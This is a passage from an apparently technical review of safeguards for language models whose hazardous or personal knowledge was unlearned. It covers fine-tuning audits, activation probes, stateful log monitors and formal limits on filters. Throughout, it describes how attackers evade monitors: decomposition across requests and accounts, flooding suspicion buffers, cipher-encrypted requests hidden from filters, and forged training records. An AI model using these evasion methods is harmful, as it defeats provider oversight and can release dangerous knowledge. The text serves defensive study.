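The agent used what it read in the data to decide what to ask the model and how to adapt the test. Adding questions and the adapted test to the data more than doubled detection at both false-positive rates. More tools did not always help, though. At a 1% false-positive rate, the agent detected 20.3% of attacks with the data and questions but no test, fewer than with the data alone. The best result, 56.2%, depends heavily on one audit. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm, and raising the cut-off to avoid it reduced detection to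 6.2%. The repeated audits with a final review are a safer choice because their detection rate hardly depends on this one case. All these false-positive rates come from only five harmless jobs, which can't represent a provider's customers.

If the 56.2% detection rate held in practice and 10 of 1,000 training jobs were attacks, the agent would flag five or six of the attacks and about ten of the innocent jobs. An attacker who made three independent attempts would have about an 82% chance (1 − 0.562³) of getting at least one through, unless the provider closed the account after the first flag.

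An audit using only the data and questions cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average training job. Egler and colleagues did not use the more capable Claude Opus 4 as the auditor because its safeguards made it refuse to discuss weapons or some of the suspicious data. An agent that checks for recovered weapons knowledge would need an exemption from such safeguards.

Part of the audit is easier for an unlearned model because the provider knows which knowledge should be missing and can test for it with the same questions before and after the customer's training. An increase in correct answers is a reason not to serve the model, whatever the customer intended. But McKinney and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment suggests that models will often fail this test after innocent training too. A provider that rejected every model whose forgotten knowledge returned might have to reject many ordinary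 jobs, and it couldn't treat a failed audit as evidence of an attack.

The input and output checks also apply to a fine-tuned model that the provider serves. Hu and colleagues describe such filters as a simple defence, because a customer who has restored the knowledge must still get a question and its answer past them. They did not test the combination.

### Reading the customer's model from inside

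A provider that serves the customer's model can also read the model's activations as it handles requests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) trained a linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-70B to recognise harmful requests. The training activations came from several fine-tuned copies of the model, some harmless and some malicious, so that the probe would work on copies left out of its training. None of these models had been unlearned.

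The probe detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of harmful requests on three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Its accuracy was at least 99.6% on copies trained for unfamiliar harmless purposes. Asking the fine-tuned model to judge the requests worked less well on the hardest attack, at 88.5%, and an attacker can train the model to judge badly. The experiments did not include attackers who knew about the probe and trained the model to evade it.

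A provider of an unlearned model would have to train its own probe to recognise the forgotten topic. It could also compare activations before and after the customer's fine-tuning to see whether they have moved back towards those of the original model. Xiao and colleagues measured this kind of recovery to explain relearning, but did not use it as an alarm.

Activations are less useful for predicting what future training will restore. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the RMU model's internal layers. Accuracy on biology questions was only 31.8% at the best layer, not far above guessing, although training on a few texts raised the same model's score above 60%. The provider therefore has to examine each model after training.

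### Reapplying the unlearning update

If innocent training often revives forgotten knowledge, the provider needs a way to repair models as well as reject them. McKinney and colleagues propose adding the original unlearning update back after each customer's training. With θ again standing for the weights, the provider serves

$$\theta_{served} = \theta_{customer} + (\theta_{unlearned} - \theta_{original})$$

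Suppose unlearning lowered one weight from 0.500 to 0.498, and the customer's training then moved it to 0.503. The provider subtracts the same 0.002 again and serves 0.501. It does this for every weight that unlearning changed, which takes very little compute because no further training is needed.

The update has to do little damage elsewhere, because every customer's model will receive it. K-FADE computes it in steps of the form

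$$\theta + \eta \, G^{-1} \nabla L_{forget}(\theta)$$

where the gradient ∇L points towards a larger error on the forget set and η sets the size of the step. The matrix G estimates how much each change in the weights would alter the model's output on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would disturb that output and favours those that mostly affect the forget set. McKinney and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original on 30,000 ordinary instructions. K-FADE changed the predicted word probabilities a little over half as much as RMU did, and less than half as much as ELM.

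Reapplying the K-FADE update lowered the biology score again, even in models that had trained directly on part of the forget set, but it only partly restored the unlearning. It worked better than reapplying the updates from RMU or ELM. The attacks were short and were not designed to counter the repair, so a customer who expects it might train for longer to offset it. A provider would still need to audit the repaired model and check that it performs the task the customer paid for.

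The repair works only while the provider controls the weights, because anyone with a copy can fine-tune it and skip the repair. The stored update is also sensitive, since anyone who has the unlearned weights can subtract the update from them to recover the original model exactly. K-FADE has no formal guarantee of deletion, so reapplying it can't by itself satisfy an erasure request.

### Giving approved users the original model

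Reapplying the update is meant to keep the forgotten knowledge from everyone, but a virologist or a security analyst may need it for legitimate work. In 2024, Li and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the original model available to approved users, an arrangement known as structured access. Ordinary customers could still fine-tune, because the provider would apply unlearning before serving the result. K-FADE later offered a way to repeat the unlearning for each customer with little compute.

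This arrangement would also give legitimate users less reason to reverse the unlearning. An approved virologist has no need to retrain the public model on biology papers to recover the knowledge it lost. Many people without approval will still upload such papers for other purposes, so the provider can't assume those uploads are attacks.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that unlearning takes no account of who is asking, even though the same answer can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. Filters and safety training use context, but they infer it from the request, where anyone can claim to be a researcher. Wybitul proposes checking credentials that are harder to fake. A classifier sorts each answer into a risk category, and the system releases the answer only if the user has the credentials for that category.

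In the simplest version, most questions require no verification. Questions about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution, through an official email address and confirmation from an authorised representative. If the classifier rates an answer as high-risk with high confidence, the provider refuses to give it to an unverified user and tells them which credential they need. The provider lets borderline answers through but records them for later review, and it also logs what verified users do.

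Wybitul expects the credential check to stop unverified users from splitting a high-risk request into smaller questions, because the individual answers would also require credentials. But the classifier would have to recognise each piece as high-risk, and the pieces are likely to be borderline. To help it do so, Wybitul suggests training a small module inside the model to hold the specialised knowledge. The credential check would then run whenever that module activates. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has shown that it works in a large model.

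The two proposals fail in different ways. Under Li and colleagues' plan, a customer without approval reaches only the unlearned model and still has to recover the knowledge. Under Wybitul's, everyone uses a model that has the knowledge, so one mistake by the classifier can release a full answer. But Wybitul's plan gives approved users access only to the categories they need, so a stolen virology account would not unlock advanced cybersecurity. A stolen account for Li and colleagues' original model would unlock everything.

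Verification takes staff time or payments to an outside service. Wybitul limits this burden by requiring verification only for high-risk topics. Verification also excludes some legitimate users. An independent security researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and a small laboratory may not be on any list of recognised ones. Wybitul acknowledges unequal access, the loss of privacy and the annoyance of false alarms. Suppose 2,000 people apply, four of them with bad intentions, and the check rejects three of those four and 5% of everyone else. It would turn away about 100 legitimate applicants and still admit one malicious user.

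An institutional email address can show where someone works but not what they plan to do, and anyone who steals the account gets its permissions. The provider can reduce the damage by asking approved users to confirm their identity again before sensitive work and by withholding fine-tuning access from users who only need to ask the model questions.

The provider must also keep the unrestricted model for as long as approved users need it. Its weights are more useful to a thief than any single account, because a stolen copy works without filters, logs or permissions. A provider may accept this risk for hazardous biology, but accepting it for personal data makes little sense. If Carmen Montenegro were a real person who had asked for erasure, no group of users would be entitled to a model that retained her data.

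## Simulations of misuse detection in usage logs

A permission check cannot distinguish an approved virologist from a thief using the virologist's account, but a provider that keeps logs can look for differences in what the two request over the following weeks, if there are any. Logs can also help detect misuse by ordinary customers, because recovering a forgotten fact often takes many requests, each of which may look harmless alone. Most of the evidence on stateful monitoring, which examines a user's requests together, comes from artificial attacks on models that had not undergone unlearning, so applying it to recovery attempts requires some inference.

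### What a useful log contains

Each log entry needs at least the account, the time, the request and the answer. If the answer is missing, the provider can see that someone asked about Montenegro but not whether the model leaked anything. Recording answers also lets the provider run an improved output check over last month's traffic and find out who received the genre.

Each log entry should also name the model version, including its compression and sampling settings, so that the provider knows which answers to re-examine if an update revives forgotten material. The log should keep filter scores below the cut-off too, because thirty requests from one account that score just under it may indicate misuse, even though a single one means little. For fine-tuning jobs, the log should link the uploaded data, the trained copy and its audit results to the questions the customer later asks that copy.

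An account name is a weak identifier because one person can open several accounts. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) suggests identifiers that are harder to spread across accounts, such as payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and network addresses. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that timing and routing can also link requests, and proves limits on what monitors can do when accounts stay unlinkable.

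A detailed log is itself sensitive, because if the model leaks a fact that the provider promised to erase, the log stores a new copy of it. The provider could instead record only which item of the forget set an answer matched, but then it could not re-check the answer with a better filter.

### Traces of a recovery attempt

Experiments on recovering forgotten knowledge suggest four patterns to look for in usage logs. These patterns are inferences, because the experiments measured how much knowledge came back and did not test whether a provider could find the attempts in a log.

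| Pattern in the log | Why a recovery attempt might produce it | Who else might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Many rewordings of one question | Rybak and colleagues' questioner wrote up to 4,220 versions per fact | A student who did not understand the answer |
| Clusters of near-refusals, such as vague answers or "I don't know" | Many tries fail before one succeeds | Anyone interested in a topic the model handles badly |
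| The same question sent again and again | Some facts appear in only a small share of random replies | A developer's automatic tests |
| A training job, then questions on a forgotten topic | The customer needs to ask the retrained copy for the facts | A laboratory that trains a model on its own papers and then uses it |

Searching usage logs for misuse is easier for the provider of an unlearned model because it knows which topics the model is supposed to have forgotten. Hardly any innocent customer will ask about two obscure novelists forty times, whereas repeated questions about virology are much weaker evidence of misuse.

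Searching for jailbreak language would be a poor substitute. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a word list for such language matched 0.43% of user messages in public chats on a model-comparison site, which attracts many jailbreakers. At that rate, 10,000 daily requests would produce 43 matches, about twice the 20 recovery attempts in the earlier example. The search would also miss the many recovery attempts that are not jailbreaks. A general moderation filter would do no better, since even an instruction to ignore the rules contains nothing toxic.

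### Judging one account's requests together

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test of account-level monitoring by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused to give it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions passed, along with some on cybersecurity.

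Decomposition worked well on these questions. A weak model split each one into harmless-looking parts, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. Decomposition raised the share to 50.6%.

The detectors had to distinguish the parts of these questions from those of ordinary WMDP questions, which most models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that judges one request at a time, scored an AUC of 0.60, little better than chance. Training it on a fifth of the data raised this to 0.76. It did better on jailbreaks of the same dangerous questions, scoring 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

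Brown and colleagues then added a memory for each account, which works as follows:

1. The trained guard scores every new request for how harmful it looks.
2. The system keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring requests and drops the rest. If there are fewer than 30, it keeps them all.
3. It lists the stored requests for a language model, from most to least suspicious.
4. The language model looks for a pattern across the list and labels the account harmful or harmless.
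5. If the label is "harmful", the provider refuses the account's later requests.

With this buffer, the AUC of Llama-3-70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained guard, a much smaller model, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79 when it judged the list itself. The benefit evidently depends on how well the second model can connect the requests.

A simpler design would judge only the most recent requests, and an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push out the harmful ones. The buffer avoids this by keeping the most suspicious requests, but harmless traffic still weakens it because the guard's scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap. Suppose 20 of an account's 40 requests belong to a decomposed task, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.76. The buffer would hold about 18 of the 20 harmful requests and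 12 harmless ones. If the attacker added 360 harmless requests, it would hold only about 6 harmful requests and 24 harmless ones. Brown and colleagues found that mixing in harmless traffic still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried.

The benchmark's labels do not quite fit a provider whose model has unlearned WMDP's topics. Brown and colleagues label the parts of ordinary WMDP questions as harmless, but those questions cover material this provider's model was made to forget. The provider would have to relabel those parts before training a guard. The task might then become easier, since the guard would separate hazardous biology from other subjects rather than more dangerous biology from less dangerous biology.

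### An inventory of what the account has obtained

Isak and Dressman compared a similar buffer with a method that reads the model's answers instead of ranking the requests. Experts first list the components that an attack requires. After each session, a language model marks which of them the answers supplied. If *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the lists of marks for an account's *n* sessions, its inventory is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

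so a component counts once it has appeared in any session. Repeated answers and harmless sessions add nothing. The system flags the account when its inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any listed attack.

The test had 336 cases. The attacks, which involved phishing and an incendiary device, obtained each component in a separate session. Judging sessions one at a time detected 44.6% of the attacks. A buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages detected 72%, and the inventory detected 75%. If half of the cases were attacks, the last two methods differ by only about five attacks, too few to show which is better.

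A larger difference appeared when Isak and Dressman flooded the history with copies of one attack session. With 25 copies, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and the inventory's from 73% to 66%. These numbers are noisy, since the buffer's recall had risen to 70% with five copies. Removing duplicates before ranking would probably prevent much of the drop, but an attacker could send reworded copies instead.

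Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions made little difference to either method. This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' result, but Brown and colleagues used harmless requests from the same subjects as the harmful ones. Isak and Dressman took much of their harmless material from ordinary chatbot conversations, which are easier to tell apart from an attack.

For an unlearned model, the forget set could provide the list of components. The inventory would record, for example, how many of the 20 facts about Montenegro an account had obtained. This suits dangerous topics, where one component may be useless without the others. But if the developer promised to erase personal data, that promise is broken as soon as an account obtains one item.

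### Attempts spread over several accounts

Anyone who changes accounts starts with an empty buffer, so *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) groups requests by similarity across all accounts. A standard monitor scores each request, and the system assigns the request to clusters of similar earlier ones. When a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious of the others and decides whether to refuse it. This step is rare, so the added delay was negligible for about 99% of the simulated traffic.

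The attacks were hacking exercises that one model divided among several copies of another, none of which was given the overall goal. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% and refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the single-conversation monitor caught 55%, both with a false-positive rate of 1.47%. At that rate, either monitor would interrupt about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, and real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

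Six people also spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They reused variants of the same attack, even after changing accounts, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related ones built up across sessions. The experiment supports looking for many rewordings of a request, although the attackers were attempting hacking tasks rather than trying to recover forgotten facts. Changing the vocabulary or renaming files could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters, so Brown and colleagues now let a request belong to several clusters.

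Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, inserted artificial campaigns into logs of real chats. In each campaign, 50 accounts together collected answers for training a copy of the model. A detector whose threshold was set once on early weeks, to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, raised one in 12% of later weeks because ordinary usage had changed. A detector that adjusted its threshold to recent traffic caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the weeks held out for a final test.

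Innocent groups of accounts can look as coordinated as attackers. When Khilar had 3 or 10 accounts run an ordinary set of mathematics questions, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying. A business customer auditing an unlearned model with TOFU would probably trigger similar false alarms. An attacker can also increase a campaign slowly, so that its traffic becomes part of the monitor's baseline for normal use. Khilar found no usable detector when attackers held 2.5% or less of the accounts.

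Khilar's campaigns to copy a whole model sent about 1,640 requests each week. Recovering forgotten facts takes far fewer, which leaves less evidence. But these requests concern a narrow topic that the provider knows in advance and can search for directly.

### When the first flag comes

Even an accurate flag may come after the user has the answer. If each try has a 1% chance of causing a leak, as in the audit example, a provider that blocks the account after 30 tries has a 26% chance of being too late. That chance rises to 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300, so a provider that reads its log only at the end of the day would probably find the leak too late to prevent it.

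A task that needs several answers gives the provider more time to intervene, because blocking the last one may leave the user with an incomplete result. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (October 2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured whether monitors raise the alarm in time. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The transcripts include decomposed attacks, malicious instructions hidden in an email or other tool output, harmless tasks, and refusals. The models had not undergone unlearning.

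For each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues marked a window that begins when the agent first commits to a harmful step and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor's first flag counts as well timed only if it falls within this window. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68.

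They tested 17 monitor set-ups, most of which read the transcript as it grows and score how suspicious it looks. The table shows results on decomposed attacks for four of these set-ups, all using Google's Gemma 4 model, with at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
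| The purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages picked out by a first model call | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. The timing figures are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing the cut-offs on separate data lowered the well-timed share by about 12 percentage points on average.

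Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and at most 3% of attacks were first flagged after the harm was done. Early flags are better than late ones for preventing leaks, but they rest on weaker evidence. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or searching for someone's login details. A provider that blocks accounts at this stage will sometimes block people who would never have gone further.

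The monitors also flagged many transcripts in which the agent refused. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts with most models. The benchmark counts these as false positives because no harm followed. A provider looking for recovery attempts may want some of these flags, because a refused question about Montenegro can be the first of many tries. The provider should treat such a flag as a reason to watch the account, not as proof of a leak.

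### False flags among a million accounts

Suppose the service has one million accounts, 50 of which belong to attackers, and its log monitor flags 90% of the attackers' accounts. It then flags 45 of them, and its false-positive rate determines how many innocent accounts it also flags.

| False-positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Attackers flagged | Real attackers among all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
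| 10% | About 100,000 | 45 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 45 | 1 in 220 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 45 | 1 in 3 |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking the flagged accounts takes about 24 hours at the lowest rate, about 1,700 hours at 1%, and nearly 17,000 hours at 10%, the limit at which Pramod and colleagues report their main results. With a limit of 2%, five of their six main combinations of monitor and threat had no usable cut-off, because too many harmless transcripts received the highest scores.

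An AUC of 0.86, like that of Brown and colleagues' buffer, would be far too low. If the scores of attackers and innocent users follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with this AUC would find about 1% of attackers at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or fewer than one of the 50. Finding 90% at that rate would require an AUC of about 0.9998.

The false-flag rate per conversation understates a customer's chance of being wrongly flagged over many conversations. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent, someone who has 20 harmless conversations in a month has an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

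Small tests also cannot establish a false-flag rate as low as 0.01%. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, a provider would need to test about 30,000 innocent accounts without a single false flag. *Let Them Steal* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to copy a model's knowledge on 500 simulated innocent sessions. Even a perfect result would only show that the rate was probably below 0.6%. Some unusual but innocent use also scored near the detector's alarm threshold of 0.6. For simulated users who asked for one definition after another, as if preparing for an exam, the top 5% of scores began at 0.57.

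A second, more careful review can reduce the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent users flagged at the 1% rate, about 40 attackers and 100 innocent users remain. This assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes, but if the first stage wrongly flags a virology student, the second may well do the same.

The provider of an unlearned model can also limit the search to accounts that have asked about the forgotten topic. If only 1,000 of the million accounts ever ask about the two novelists, and all 50 attackers are among them, a 10% false-positive rate flags only 95 innocent users alongside 45 attackers. The gain is smaller for hazardous biology, because perhaps 100,000 accounts ask about related subjects, and the same rate would flag about 10,000 innocent users. Limiting the search also depends on recognising the topic, so a user whose questions hide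 it from the input check may also escape the log search.

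## Mathematical limits of filters, audits and logs

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no input filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful request. A provider can train a better filter when one misses a disguised question, but training cannot remove this limit. The proof relies on a common cryptographic assumption and does not cover every kind of safeguard.

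### Requests that only the model can read

Ball and colleagues assume that the model would give a harmful answer to some requests. The developers may query the model as often as they like while training the filter. Once deployed, the filter receives only the request, cannot read the model's internals, and has much less computing time than the model.

They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are calculations that take a set amount of time, which nobody can shorten by adding more computers. The classic one squares a number *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*:

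$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here *n* is the product of two primes, and whoever chose them has a shortcut. Take *n* = 3 × 11 = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows the primes can subtract 1 from each and multiply to get 2 × 10 = 20. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 20 leaves a remainder of 4, and computing 2⁴ = 16 gives the same answer in two squarings. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, no published method can recover them from *n* in a practical time, so everyone else has to do all *t* squarings.

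An attacker can therefore make a puzzle quickly and use its solution to encrypt a harmful request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter does not. In the proof, the attacker also makes the message look ordinary by generating it with software that picks words partly at random, using the encrypted request in place of the random numbers. Encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key, so the filter cannot distinguish the result from an innocent prompt. Its AUC on such requests is about 0.5, and if it wrongly flags 1% of innocent prompts, it catches only about 1% of the hidden requests.

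The theorem shows that a model with this weakness can exist, not that any deployed model has it. The model in the proof is built to look for hidden messages, which Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, as in the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The scenario is more plausible when a provider offers fine-tuning, because a customer can train a private copy to understand a cipher. A related theorem shows that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with far more computing power than the model cannot detect the hidden requests unless it can break the encryption.

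Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output checks, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. If a reply states Montenegro's genre in plain words, the leak is easy to recognise, and this theorem does not rule out an output check that catches it.

A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle, but the provider would then have to pay for two large models and make sure the second was safe. The theorem also does not cover probes that read the model's activations, since the model has already done the computation needed to decode the request, but this doesn't prove that probes would detect the request. Removing the knowledge is a more direct answer, because the model then can't answer the request even after decoding it. Suppressing the knowledge offers less protection, since the hidden request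 could use any wording that already draws it out.

### Harmless answers that add up

Removal does not help when a user can assemble the forbidden answer from knowledge the model was meant to keep. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this kind of leakage by how much the permitted answers raise the user's confidence in the correct forbidden answer. If that confidence rises from *p* to *p*′, the leakage is

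$$p' \log \frac{p'}{p}$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the user still has almost no idea of the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition on WMDP questions that a safety filter flagged when they were asked directly. The model answering the questions had not undergone unlearning, and the filter checked both the requests sent to it and its replies. When a small Mistral model split up the questions, average leakage in biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a jailbreak method. The filter flagged about 0.3 requests or replies per decomposition attack and 1.2 per jailbreak attack, and a typical attack used six requests. In chemistry, leakage with the same Mistral model was 0.48 for decomposition and 0.32 for jailbreaks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

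They then asked what a provider could guarantee. Suppose a safeguard treats each conversation separately and limits the expected leakage from any one answer to ε. Over *k* answers, the total is at most

$$k\varepsilon + D$$

where *D* is the additional leakage that arises when the answers depend on one another. *D* is zero if the answers are independent once the true answer is fixed.

A provider can enforce the limit by withholding answers at random. If an unprotected answer could leak at most *M*, the provider returns the real answer with probability ε/*M* and an empty one otherwise. Suppose *M* is 1 and the provider will tolerate a total leak of 0.1 over ten questions. Then ε, the limit per question, is 0.01, and users get a real answer 1% of the time. If empty answers are worthless, the service loses 99% of its usefulness on every question the safeguard covers.

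More sophisticated safeguards can do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that they all face a trade-off. Limiting what attackers can learn also limits what honest users can learn, to the extent that both want the same information. Restricting virology information would deprive a virology student of a lot, but hardly anyone needs the facts that reveal one novelist's genre.

A provider cannot feasibly apply the bound to a real service, because doing so requires knowing the worst case over every possible question and everything an attacker might already know. The result does not rule out looser limits for verified users or a cap on how many questions one person may ask.

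### Forged training records

A provider that deletes personal data may also have to prove the deletion to the person who requested it. It could show a training record, which is different from a log of customers' requests. The record lists the batch of examples used at each training step and the weights before and after. An auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that the weights match, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

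In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that an operator can forge the record of a model's training. Wherever a recorded batch contains data the operator promised to delete, the operator substitutes another batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. The edited record then shows no use of that data, even though the model was trained on it and has not been changed.

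This is possible because training averages the changes suggested by all the examples in a batch. If the individual changes have a total variance of σ², the probability that the average for *b* random examples is at least ε away from the overall mean is no more than

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}$$

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the chance that a batch falls more than ε from the mean is at most 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so large batches are nearly interchangeable.

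The theorem assumes that the operator can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples from a source where each example has zero probability. Then, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one whose training record the operator can forge using entirely different data. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, cite this result as a reason to stop defining unlearning by how a model was trained. They call the real and forged histories identical, which is slightly too strong because the theorem does not cover a tolerance of zero.

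Thudi and colleagues also forged single training steps for a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the forged weights differed from the real ones by only about 10⁻⁶. But in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences that arise when an honest operator repeats a step. An auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of ordinary rounding can therefore detect the existing attacks, and with the original hardware and software could require an exact match.

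Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimated how rare suitable substitutes are. Under mild assumptions about the model, the volume of possible examples that match a given update to within ε shrinks roughly as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where *d* is the number of values that describe an example and *r* is the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on the update. If *d* − *r* is 10, a tolerance ten times smaller reduces the volume by a factor of 100,000. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need unusual examples, which an auditor could spot with statistical tests.

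Rarity is less reassuring when the training data contains near-copies. A second, slightly reworded set of the Montenegro questions would be a good substitute for the first and would look normal. Text collected from the web contains many near-copies, and an honest operator who deleted only one of them would also leave the facts in the model.

An operator's record is therefore useful evidence if an auditor can repeat its steps, but it is not proof by itself.

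### What outside attestation would add

Trusted hardware could show that the recorded computation took place. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) explains that an enclave, an isolated area of a processor, can issue a signed report that it has loaded the expected unlearning code. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show, without revealing the data or the model, that the operator did a calculation correctly. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, covers systems that use trusted hardware and others that use cryptographic proofs.

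Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *zkUnlearner* that neither technique stops forging by itself. An operator that still chooses the batches can select one that imitates the deleted data, train on it inside the enclave and get a valid report. Their system therefore chooses batches at random, in a way that anyone can verify. The operator must also prove how closely the update from each selected example resembles the update from the deleted data, so that an auditor can find near-copies.

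Their system verifies full retraining. A provider could get an attestation for a method that takes less computation, such as RMU, but it would only prove that the provider ran RMU, not that the knowledge is gone. Unless the attestation also covers which models the provider stores and serves, the provider could keep the original model or serve customers a different one. Thudi and colleagues expect such checks to cost too much for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could carry them out.

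### A statistical guarantee about outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues prefer a model that trained on someone's data but provably does not reveal it to one that never saw the data but might reveal it anyway. They show that an image generator whose image collection contained only openly licensed photographs can still draw a recognisable SpongeBob. The collection may have included pictures with some of the character's features, but the example still shows that leaving out particular files does not determine what a model will produce.

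They propose defining unlearning by two rates. At least a share 1 − α of the model's outputs must pass a chosen test on material it should keep, and at least a share β must fail the same test on material it should forget. If the test is whether the answer is correct, the company might promise that the model answers 95% of questions about the other novelists correctly and gets 99% of those about the two forgotten ones wrong. The definition works less well for harmful content, because if passing meant "not toxic", the second condition would require toxic answers about the forgotten topic.

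Conformal risk control is a method that can turn test results into a promise about future requests. Suppose an output check blocks every answer that scores above a cut-off. The provider tries it on *n* calibration questions and records a loss *L*ᵢ for each, with 1 for a forbidden answer that gets through, 0 for none, and a fraction for a partial leak. It then chooses the least strict cut-off for which

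$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_n + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is now the highest leakage rate the provider will accept. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected loss on the next request is then at most α. The extra 1 in the numerator counts that request as a leak in advance.

With 999 calibration questions and a target of 1%, at most nine full leaks may pass, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. Ten leaks would give 1.1%, so the provider would need a stricter cut-off. With only the 40 questions about the two forgotten novelists, the lowest target the provider could support would be 1/41, or about 2.4%, even if none of them leaked.

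For the same clean result on 40 questions, the audit calculation gave an upper limit of about 7% on the leakage rate. This is a 95% confidence limit based on the calibration sample the provider actually has, whereas the 2.4% is an average over all the samples it might have drawn. Likewise, at a fixed cut-off, nine leaks in 999 questions are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.6%.

The rule also requires that a stricter setting never let through anything a looser one blocked. A cut-off on scores meets this condition, but the strength of an unlearning method may not, since stronger unlearning could turn a wrong answer back into the right one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers guarantees for such cases, which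 depend on how much the risk changes when one example is added to or removed from the calibration data.

A valid guarantee that the average leak rate is at most 1% can still allow a serious leak. If one of 40 facts leaks 40% of the time and the others never do, the average is 1%.

### When the attacker chooses the questions

The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the next request are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The rule works roughly because at most ten of the 1,000 cases, including the new request, can be leaks, and the new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Its chance of being a leak is therefore at most 1%.

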